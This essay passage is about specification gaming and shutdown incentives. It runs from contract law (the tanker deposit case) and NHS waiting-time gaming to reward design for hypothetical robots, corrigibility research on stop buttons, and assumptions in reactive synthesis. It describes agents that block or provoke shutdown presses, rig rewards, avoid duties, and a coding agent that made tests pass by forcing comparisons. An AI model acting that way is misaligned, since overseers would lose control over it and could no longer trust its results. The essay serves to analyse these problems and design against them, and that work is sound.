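The question for the courts was what kind of claim this gave the sellers. A claim in debt is for the agreed sum, whether or not the seller lost anything, while damages compensate for a loss. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Deemed fulfilment or wish fulfilment?* (2025), points out that damages could be lower than the debt. Suppose a tanker's agreed price is $40 million and its deposit $4 million:

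| Market price when the contract ends | Deposit claimed as a debt | Loss from having to sell at the market price |
|---|---|---|
| $42 million | $4 million | none |
| $38 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| $34 million | $4 million | $6 million |

The arbitrators awarded the sellers the deposits as a debt, the High Court reversed the award, and the Court of Appeal restored it. In November 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the sellers could claim only damages. The courts decided the case on the assumption that the tankers were worth more than the agreed price when the contracts ended, as in the first row. Kennedy and Morton, in *The death of deemed fulfilment*, conclude that the sellers could recover only nominal damages.

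### Treating the condition as fulfilled, or awarding damages

The Court of Appeal's ruling reflected the maxim that nobody should profit from their own wrong, as Gatehouse Chambers explained in *King Crude Carriers SA -v- Ridgebury November LLC [2024] EWCA Civ 719* (2024). If damages are close to zero, a buyer who regrets a purchase can avoid paying the deposit by not sending in the paperwork.

The purpose of a deposit also supports the sellers' case. A deposit guarantees that the buyer is serious. Chu (2025), in *The place of deemed fulfilment of condition*, adds that it pays the seller for keeping the property off the market and giving up the chance of a better price. On this view, the sellers had earned the deposits by committing themselves to the sale. Chu also argues that the buyers owed the deposits from the day they signed, and that the account was only a way of paying. The Supreme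 Court later rejected this reading because, under these contracts, no debt arose until the accounts were open.

One of the court's objections to deemed fulfilment was that it makes legal reasoning less transparent, because the court has to pretend that a condition was fulfilled when it was not. This fiction would also upset settled rules about other contracts. In *Colley v Overseas Exporters* (1921), a buyer failed to name a suitable ship, so ownership of the goods never passed. Under deemed fulfilment, the buyer would have owed the full price for goods that still belonged to the seller. Chu notes that English law let the seller claim damages in such cases, but not the price.

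The Supreme Court also declined to add a term to the tanker contracts. Some of the terms the sellers proposed would have made the buyers pay the sellers directly, although the contracts required payment to a third party. The court said English law has no general presumption that a contract prevents a party from taking advantage of its own wrong.

Finally, the court saw no injustice in limiting the sellers to damages. On the assumed facts, this is the hardest of its reasons to accept, because the buyers broke a promise and might pay almost nothing in damages. But the sellers still had three ships worth more than the agreed price. Whether they suffered an injustice depends on whether the deposits were meant to cover losses or to make it costly for the buyers to back out. Kennedy and Morton had agreed with the Court of Appeal's result, but they welcome the certainty the Supreme Court's judgment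 brings.

The sellers would probably have done better under section 245, the American rule. The buyers' breach kept the accounts from opening, so that rule would excuse the missing condition. English law also recognizes that the breach caused this, but it treats the breach as a separate wrong and the condition as unmet.

### Conditions that a party may refuse to fulfil

Someone who promises to pay only if they feel like it hasn't promised anything. Chu therefore argues that when a condition depends entirely on the person who promised to pay, courts should interpret it narrowly if that matches what the parties intended. In *Dallman v King* (1837), a landlord had to bear certain expenses if he approved of them. The court held that he couldn't withhold approval capriciously, and that if he did, he had to bear the expenses anyway. Chu thinks this follows from the fact that the parties can't have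 meant to leave the matter to his whim, whether or not the landlord broke a separate promise.

In other contracts, the parties intend to leave one of them free to decide whether the condition is met. In *Luxor v Cooper* (1941), an agent was to earn a commission if the owner made a deal with a buyer the agent had found. The owner never made the deal, and the agent's lawyer conceded that the agent could not claim the commission as a debt. Chu explains that the condition applied in full in such a contract.

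The landlord and the owner each prevented the event that would have required them to pay. The verdicts differ for the same reason as with the two hospital robots: the people who made the two rules wanted different things.

### Patients waiting outside the emergency department

Public bodies face the problem when they measure performance. In the early 2000s, the English health service had a target that patients spend no more than four hours in a hospital emergency department. The government published yearly ratings of hospitals, and managers could lose their jobs over poor figures. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what such targets achieved.

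The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in the emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% between April and June 2004, although more people were using emergency departments. Auditors also found evidence that shorter stays had made patients more satisfied. But for 2004/05, the official share of patients who stayed no more than four hours was 96%, while only 77% of patients in a survey reported such a short stay.

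Bevan and Hood describe several ways hospitals improved their figures. One was to keep patients in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them within four hours. A patient who spent 90 minutes in the ambulance and three and a half hours inside had waited five hours, but the hospital still met the target.

Here the trigger is the patient's entry into the department, which the hospital delayed but did not permanently prevent. Delay helps because the response has a deadline. If the patient only had to leave the department eventually, the hospital would gain nothing by waiting. The delay also harmed people the target didn't cover, because an ambulance waiting outside a hospital can't answer another call. Bevan and Hood refer to a case in which someone died.

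Other tactics did not prevent the trigger. Some hospitals brought in extra staff or cancelled operations while the government was measuring their performance. The extra staff did provide the response, though perhaps only during that period. Under a separate target, which required a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Counting trolleys as beds is closer to what the coding agent did when it made every test comparison come out as correct.

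Two further examples are closer to the idle warehouse robot, but the evidence for them is thin. Family doctors had a target to see patients within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told Prime Minister Tony Blair that many practices had therefore stopped booking appointments further ahead. A patient who wanted an appointment the following week couldn't make the request that would have counted as late. Bevan and Hood also mention anecdotal reports that surgeons avoided high-risk patients after their death rates became public. With a typical death rate of 2%, a surgeon who performs 100 operations a year expects two deaths, so one more death raises the rate by half. A surgeon who refuses the riskiest patients, who stand to gain most from surgery, resembles the robot that leaves heavy parcels on the dock.

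Bevan and Hood's evidence that hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances comes from a 2003 report by a health inspectorate, and they don't estimate how many hospitals did this. They stress that nobody systematically audited the figures, and that signs of gaming mostly came to light by accident. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations engaged in other kinds of manipulation, such as altering ambulance response times. A line of ambulances isn't proof of gaming, since it also forms when a department is full. To tell the difference, an inspector would need to know whether the hospital had room for the patients it kept waiting.

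The government stopped publishing the yearly ratings after the fifth set in July 2005, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). Ending the ratings changes what a hospital gains from a good waiting-time figure, but it doesn't change when the clock starts. The clock would have to start when the ambulance arrives for the figure to include the wait outside.

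Bevan and Hood use a broader criterion for gaming than the courts do. They count "hitting the target and missing the point" as gaming, along with worse performance in areas without targets, whether or not the hospital had promised to admit patients at once. This criterion works because hardly anyone doubts what an emergency department is for. Two companies that trade tankers may want opposite things from the same clause, so a court has more reason to ask what they promised each other.

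### What carries over to trained agents

A reviewer can ask whether a trained agent was bound to let the trigger happen, just as a court asks whether a buyer was. That duty may be in a separate written rule, like the clause about documents in the tanker contracts. It may also follow from the nature of the task, like the duty to prepare the face in Lord Blackburn's judgment. If neither the rules nor the task settles the matter, the reviewer has to rely on the designer's ranking of the outcomes.

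The question of whether a party's conduct caused the trigger's absence also applies to agents, and is often easier to answer for them. A reviewer with a simulator can repeat a shift with a different policy and count the pick-ups, whereas the House of Lords couldn't go back and give the digging machine its trial. If only the logs remain, the reviewer could follow *Jacobs* and ask the developer to show that the trigger would have been absent anyway.

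Good faith has no clear counterpart for a robot, which has made no promise that a reviewer could accuse it of betraying. Nor does a robot have rights, as Alcaraz points out. The Supreme Court wanted contracts to be predictable partly because companies rely on their wording. A robot has no business plans to protect, but the company that built it might. If a hospital ordered a robot that satisfies a certain formula, and the supplier delivered one that does so by never entering the laboratory, the hospital may still owe the full price even though the robot behaves badly.

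Remedies after the event don't carry over to learning agents either. The sellers of the tankers could claim money, but deducting points from a robot's reward doesn't compensate the people whose parcels stayed on the dock, and it changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot is still learning.

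## Changing the specification once the verdict is known

Once a reviewer knows that an agent avoided its duty and how the designer ranks the outcomes, they can recommend a change to the specification before the next round of training. The right change depends on whether the designer wants the trigger to occur, doesn't want it to occur, or wants the agent to leave it alone.

The cases are easiest to compare on one scale. No trigger earns 0, an answered trigger earns a, and a missed response costs c. If the agent responds successfully 95% of the time, triggering the duty is worth 0.95a − 0.05c on average:

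| Trigger | a | c | Average value of triggering the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | −1 | 10 | −0.95 − 0.50 = −1.45 |
| Wanted | 1 | 5 | 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70 |
| Left alone | 0 | 10 | 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 |

The first two values have the sign the designer wants, but the third doesn't. The agent should leave the trigger alone, but it loses 0.50 each time the trigger occurs, so it has a reason to prevent it.

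### Penalising an unwanted trigger

The response formula alone doesn't discourage the spill robot from entering spills, so the designer sets a to −1, which adds a small penalty for entering one. The robot then avoids spills, but it still washes if someone knocks over a drum next to it, because trying to wash is then worth −1.45 on average, compared with −10 for not trying.

The penalty for entering a spill needs to be smaller when the robot washes afterwards. If a designer worried about spills sets it at 10 either way, the robot gains nothing by washing.

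The penalties also determine how long a detour the robot accepts. If one point stands for ten minutes of lost work, the limit is 14.5 minutes. A designer who finds that too short or too long should change the penalties.

A robot that avoids spills rarely practises washing, so the designer can start some training runs in the middle of a spill. The penalty for entering the spill doesn't affect what the robot learns in those runs, because the robot can't avoid it.

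### Rewarding a wanted trigger

For the warehouse robot, the designer adds a reward of 1 for each delivery and sets the penalty for a lost parcel at 5, well below the 19 at which picking up stops being worthwhile. Each pick-up is then worth 0.70.

The limit on the penalty is lower for an untrained robot. If the robot delivers only one parcel in five, a penalty of 5 makes a pick-up worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.8 on average. A penalty below 0.25 would make it worth more than zero, so the designer could start there and raise the penalty as the robot improves.

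Adding "the robot eventually picks something up" to the formula would be a weaker remedy, because the robot could satisfy it by picking up a single parcel.

### Manufactured requests

Once a trigger is worth 0.70, the agent gains by producing more of them. The warehouse robot could deliver a parcel, carry it back to the dock and pick it up again. Suppose a shift leaves time for 40 deliveries but only one parcel has arrived. Delivering it once earns 0.70 on average, while delivering it repeatedly until it gets lost or the shift ends earns about 12.2. Each delivery follows a pick-up, as the formula requires.

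Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot with the same incentive. It works at a concert, first at the entrance, where it gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink, and later at the bar. Half of the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance is a correct guide to their age two thirds of the time. The rewards are as follows:

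- At the entrance, the robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks 1% of the guests, and the robot loses 1 if the check shows that it made the wrong decision.
- At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest without one.

A designer who tested the two rewards separately would have found nothing wrong. With only the entrance reward, the robot gives wristbands to the guests who look like adults, and with only the bar reward, it serves exactly the guests who have wristbands. With both rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because each wristband lets it sell a drink later. This earns 0.99 per guest, compared with 149/300, or about 0.50, for judging guests by their appearance.

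One solution is to base the bar reward on an event whose probability the robot can't change, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call "unriggable". They suggest asking whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's identification. The answer depends only on the guest's age, so handing out more wristbands no longer helps. The robot only has to estimate what the checks would have shown, so it doesn't have to annoy the guests by checking everyone.

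In the warehouse, the designer could reward the robot only for delivering parcels that would have been on the dock if it had stood still all day. This would exclude parcels the robot carried back, but also parcels that customers sent because it had served them well, so the robot would get no credit for attracting business. Rewarding the robot once for each customer order avoids that problem, provided it can't place orders itself.

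Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that such a hypothetical test is unsuitable if people want to use the real event to control the robot. If a manager takes away a drunk guest's wristband, the robot should stop serving that guest, whatever an identity check would have shown. For these cases, they propose basing the bar reward only on guests whom a human has checked. The robot can't influence who gets checked. However, only about one guest in a hundred would then affect the bar reward, so the robot would probably learn more slowly.

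### Compensating the agent for a trigger it should leave alone

The robot with the stop button should neither prevent presses nor provoke them. With a = 0 and c = 10, each press lowers its reward by 0.50 on average, because it fails to halt 5% of the time. The designer can add a reward of 0.50 for every press, whether or not the robot halts. The average effect of a press is then 0, so the robot gains nothing by preventing or causing one.

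The payment has to match the robot's success rate closely:

| Success rate | Expected loss per press | Net value with a payment of 0.50 | What the robot gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.00 | −1.50 | preventing presses |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 | neither |
| 0.97 | 0.30 | +0.20 | provoking presses |

A designer who underestimates the robot by two percentage points therefore gives it a reason to bump into people. The same thing happens if the estimate was correct at first and the robot later improves.

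Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the calculation must use the agent's own estimates, even where they differ from the truth, because the agent acts on them. If the robot halts 95% of the time but estimates the rate at 97%, the correct compensatory reward is 0.30.

They also give a general rule for adjusting the reward. When an agent changes from one task to another, it receives the reward it would have expected from continuing the first task, minus the reward it now expects from the second. For the concert robot, the rule deducts 1 as soon as a guest has a wristband, and the robot earns it back by serving the drink. The robot still has a reason to serve guests with wristbands, but no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

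Even a perfect compensating reward only removes the incentive to avoid the trigger. An indifferent robot could still avoid it out of habit, like many of the FrozenLake agents.

### The shutdown button

Research on agents that leave the trigger alone has been mostly theoretical, and has focused on how to design an agent that lets people switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button, should not prevent the press, should not cause it, should build other agents only if they obey the button too, and should otherwise pursue its normal goal. The researchers chose the button as a simple model of how people might correct an advanced system, and did not expect anyone to attach their version to a real system.

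In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. They prove that too low a payoff for shutting down gives the agent a reason to prevent the press, and too high a payoff gives it a reason to cause one. For example, suppose normal operation is worth 10, the programmers will press with probability 0.5, blocking the button costs 1, and pressing it is free:

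| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 16 |

The agent blocks the button in the first row and presses it in the last. In the middle row, it gains nothing by doing either. The high payoff can be dangerous even if the agent can't reach the button, because it might do something harmful to get the programmers to press it.

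A fixed payoff of 10 stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and normal operation becomes worth 30, it again has a reason to block the button. Soares and colleagues therefore examine a payment that changes with the agent's expectations, based on earlier work by Armstrong:

compensation = expected value if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down after a press

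If shutting down is worth 4, the compensation is 6 before the lottery and 26 after it. The agent still shuts down when someone presses the button, because the payment doesn't depend on what it does afterwards. But Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this solution.

The agent has no reason to maintain its ability to shut down. Suppose the stop-button robot's brakes wear out and its success rate falls from 95% to 80%. Its expected loss per press rises from 0.50 to 2.00, but the compensation rises by the same amount, so the robot wouldn't give up even 0.01 to maintain its brakes. In the paper's example, an agent on a building site writes software for heavy machinery and won't accept the slightest inconvenience to ensure the machines stop when someone presses the button.

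The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The expected value "if nobody presses" is now 10, and the compensation gives the agent the same amount after a press. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the toss. For the same reason, it would remove a device that presses the button after heads.

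How the compensating reward is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a simpler version that gives the agent the reward it would have expected from the moment it reached the button. With this version, the agent goes around the button if doing so brings even a slight benefit. The paper suggests instead giving the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

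Soares and colleagues doubt that simply penalising a very capable agent for blocking the button would work, because the agent would have a reason to search for ways of blocking it that the penalty doesn't cover. A list of forbidden actions may be good enough for a warehouse robot with only a few possible actions.

Others question whether the agent needs to be indifferent at all. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent the button press if it prefers what it expects without the press, and reliably cause the press if it has the opposite preference. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that an agent that cares about people's wishes may well care about tampering once they have asked it to stop. It may also take the request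 as a sign that continuing would do harm.

This reply works only if the agent has learned the right goals. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but doesn't know in advance what satisfies them. It would study which drugs work best, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

Thorstad also describes experiments in which Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In small grid worlds, the agents learned this almost perfectly and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But if pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five, a fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. Thorstad considers this a large loss to accept for safety. Whether it is too large depends on how much the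 designer values a longer run.

Thorstad doesn't forbid an agent from causing its own shutdown, since encouraging shutdown may be good if the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe. The designer of the stop-button robot may similarly want it to call for a stop if it notices that its brakes are failing. That exception belongs in the specification, because a robot whose reward makes it indifferent to being stopped has no reason to call for a stop.

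### Assigning the trigger to the environment

The designer can also keep the rewards and choose a trigger that the agent doesn't control. The warehouse rule could begin with the parcel's arrival, giving G(parcel on dock → F deliver). An idle robot would then violate the formula on any day a parcel arrives.

This change works when the designer wants the trigger to occur. For the spill robot, the corresponding rule would be G(spill on floor → F wash), which would make it wash after spills it never touched. Even in the warehouse, the new rule requires the robot to attempt every parcel, including those too heavy for it, unless the designer adds an exception.

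The robot might also keep parcels from reaching the dock, for instance by locking the door. In a simulator, the designer can rule this out by having parcels arrive at times that don't depend on the robot. This prevents the robot from learning to discourage customers, but also from learning that its behaviour affects them. If leaving the door locked has no effect in training, the robot may leave it locked in the real warehouse too.

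Reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from formulas, makes this division explicit. The environment controls some signals, such as requests, and the system controls others, such as grants. The rule "if the assumptions about the environment hold, then the system's guarantees hold" is another material conditional, so the system can also satisfy it by making the assumptions fail.

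### A system that forces its environment to break the rules

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives an example with two assumptions and one guarantee:

- The environment never stops making requests for good.
- After each request, the environment waits for a grant before it makes another.
- In return, the system grants every request at the next step.

The system can satisfy this specification without ever granting anything:

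1. The environment makes its first request, as it must.
2. The system withholds the grant and so breaks its guarantee.
3. If the environment makes another request, it breaks the assumption that it waits for a grant.
4. If it waits forever, it breaks the assumption that it keeps making requests.
5. One of the assumptions fails in either case, so the whole conditional is true.

The first request did occur here, so it triggered the response rule. The system instead made the "if" part of the larger conditional false, the assumption that the environment behaves well. The paper compares such a system to a coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured, and then injures one himself.

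A specification can also let the system prevent the request. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe a delivery robot that must visit a certain area whenever it receives the signal "moveit". The environment may send this signal only if the robot has just signalled "ready", so the robot can comply by never signalling "ready".

Their software gave two warnings. It reported that the robot could cope with five unexpected movements, although the area was only one cell from an obstacle, so the engineer would expect it to cope with one. It also found that the robot could satisfy the specification with "ready" permanently off. They fixed the specification by adding a guarantee that the robot signals "ready" infinitely often, which reduced the number of tolerable errors to one. The guarantee sets no deadline, so a robot could still wait a very long time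 between signals.

### Remedies for broken assumptions

One remedy is to forbid the system from breaking its guarantee first. Under this stricter reading, a system that withholds grants violates the specification, because it misses the grant at the next step before the environment has broken its assumption. But *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* shows that the remedy fails if the guarantee is the response formula G(request → F grant). This formula allows the grant to come at any later time, so the system never breaks its guarantee first. A deadline would make the remedy work again. If the system had to grant a request within ten steps, the environment could wait eleven, and the system would break its guarantee first.

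Another remedy is to check that the environment can satisfy the assumptions whatever the system does. The engineer swaps the roles and asks the program to construct an environment that always satisfies them. In the example, no such environment exists, because a system that withholds grants can force the environment to violate an assumption. The engineer could weaken the first assumption so that the environment is required to make a new request only when no earlier one is waiting for a grant. After an unanswered request, the environment could then wait forever without violating an assumption, and the system would have to grant the request to satisfy the specification.

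The full check is strict, and some useful assumptions may fail it. To find the situations that cause trouble, Ehlers and Raman add an impossible guarantee, so that the system can succeed only by making an assumption false, and look for positions from which it still succeeds. In one example, two robots share a small grid, and the specification assumes that the second robot will eventually move out of the way. With this test, they found positions from which the first robot could trap the second, making this assumption false. After they added an exception for the top row of the grid, no such positions remained.

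Assumptions can also be too strong. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) consider a system that must eventually grant every request but may not give a grant right after a "cancel" signal. No system can do this if the environment sends "cancel" at every step. Assuming that it never sends "cancel" makes the specification achievable, but the resulting system would ignore the signal. It is better to assume that after each request, the environment will at some point stop sending "cancel" unless the system has already given a grant. Chatterjee and colleagues want assumptions to be as weak as possible, but show that there isn't always a single weakest one, so the engineer may still have to choose. Similarly, assuming that no heavy parcels arrive would make the warehouse robot's task easier but wouldn't help people who send them.

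A more thorough remedy changes how the program ranks the outcomes. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* contrasts the usual ranking with a cooperative one, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

| Environment's assumptions | System's guarantees | Usual ranking | Cooperative ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold | hold | 1 | 1 |
| fail | hold | 1 | 0.75 |
| hold | fail | 0 | 0.25 |
| fail | fail | 1 | 0 |

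The system that withholds all grants belongs in the last row. It ties for first in the usual ranking but comes last in the cooperative one. Some methods aim for cooperation by constructing the system and its environment together, so that each meets its guarantees as long as the other does. Others assume that every component has its own goal and won't sacrifice that goal to harm the others.

The paper compares eleven approaches and finds that none achieves all four aims: to be correct, to do as well as possible when assumptions fail, to keep trying when success isn't certain, and to cooperate.

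### Retesting the agent

After any of these changes, the reviewer should test the new agent on three measures:

- The trigger rate is the share of opportunities in which the trigger occurs.
- The response rate is the share of triggers that get their response.
- Needless triggers are those that the agent brings about without a genuine occasion, such as picking up a parcel it has already delivered.

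Suppose customers send 200 parcels to a warehouse, and the reviewer compares the original robot with two retrained ones:

| Robot | Parcels picked up at least once | Pick-ups followed by delivery | Needless pick-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 of 200 (5%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 |
| Retrained, paid per delivery | 190 of 200 (95%) | 418 of 440 (95%) | 250 |
| Retrained, paid per customer order | 190 of 200 (95%) | 181 of 190 (95%) | 0 |

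Both retrained robots have the same trigger rate and response rate, and only the needless pick-ups show that one of them carries parcels back to the dock. The vacuity score wouldn't show it either, since both robots deliver something on almost every shift.

For the spill robot, the trigger rate should fall to almost zero. The reviewer then has to measure the response rate by starting the robot in a spill, and should check that the robot still does its other work.

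The reviewer needs a comparison for the stop button's trigger rate, since the right rate is neither zero nor as high as possible. One option is a robot on the same shifts that a person steers without trying to influence the button. It is better to count shifts as the opportunities, because the robot can't affect how many there are. If the reviewer counts only moments when someone is within reach of the button, a robot that stays away from people will have few opportunities and its rate will look normal.

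If people press the button on 20 of 1,000 shifts with the steered robot and on 45 of 1,000 with the retrained one, the difference is too large to put down to chance. But people also press more often when a robot drives badly, so the difference doesn't prove that the retrained robot provokes them on purpose. The reviewer should look at what happened just before each press.

A normal number of presses can also be misleading. An agent that links the button to bad news, as in the coin example, might cause presses on bad shifts and prevent them on good ones, leaving the total unchanged. The reviewer should therefore compare presses on shifts that were going well with presses on shifts that were going badly.

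The retest also gives a new estimate of the success rate, on which the rewards depend. If the stop-button robot now halts after 97% of presses, the reward of 0.50 is too high. If the robot's own estimate matches, the designer should lower the reward to 0.30 and repeat the test.
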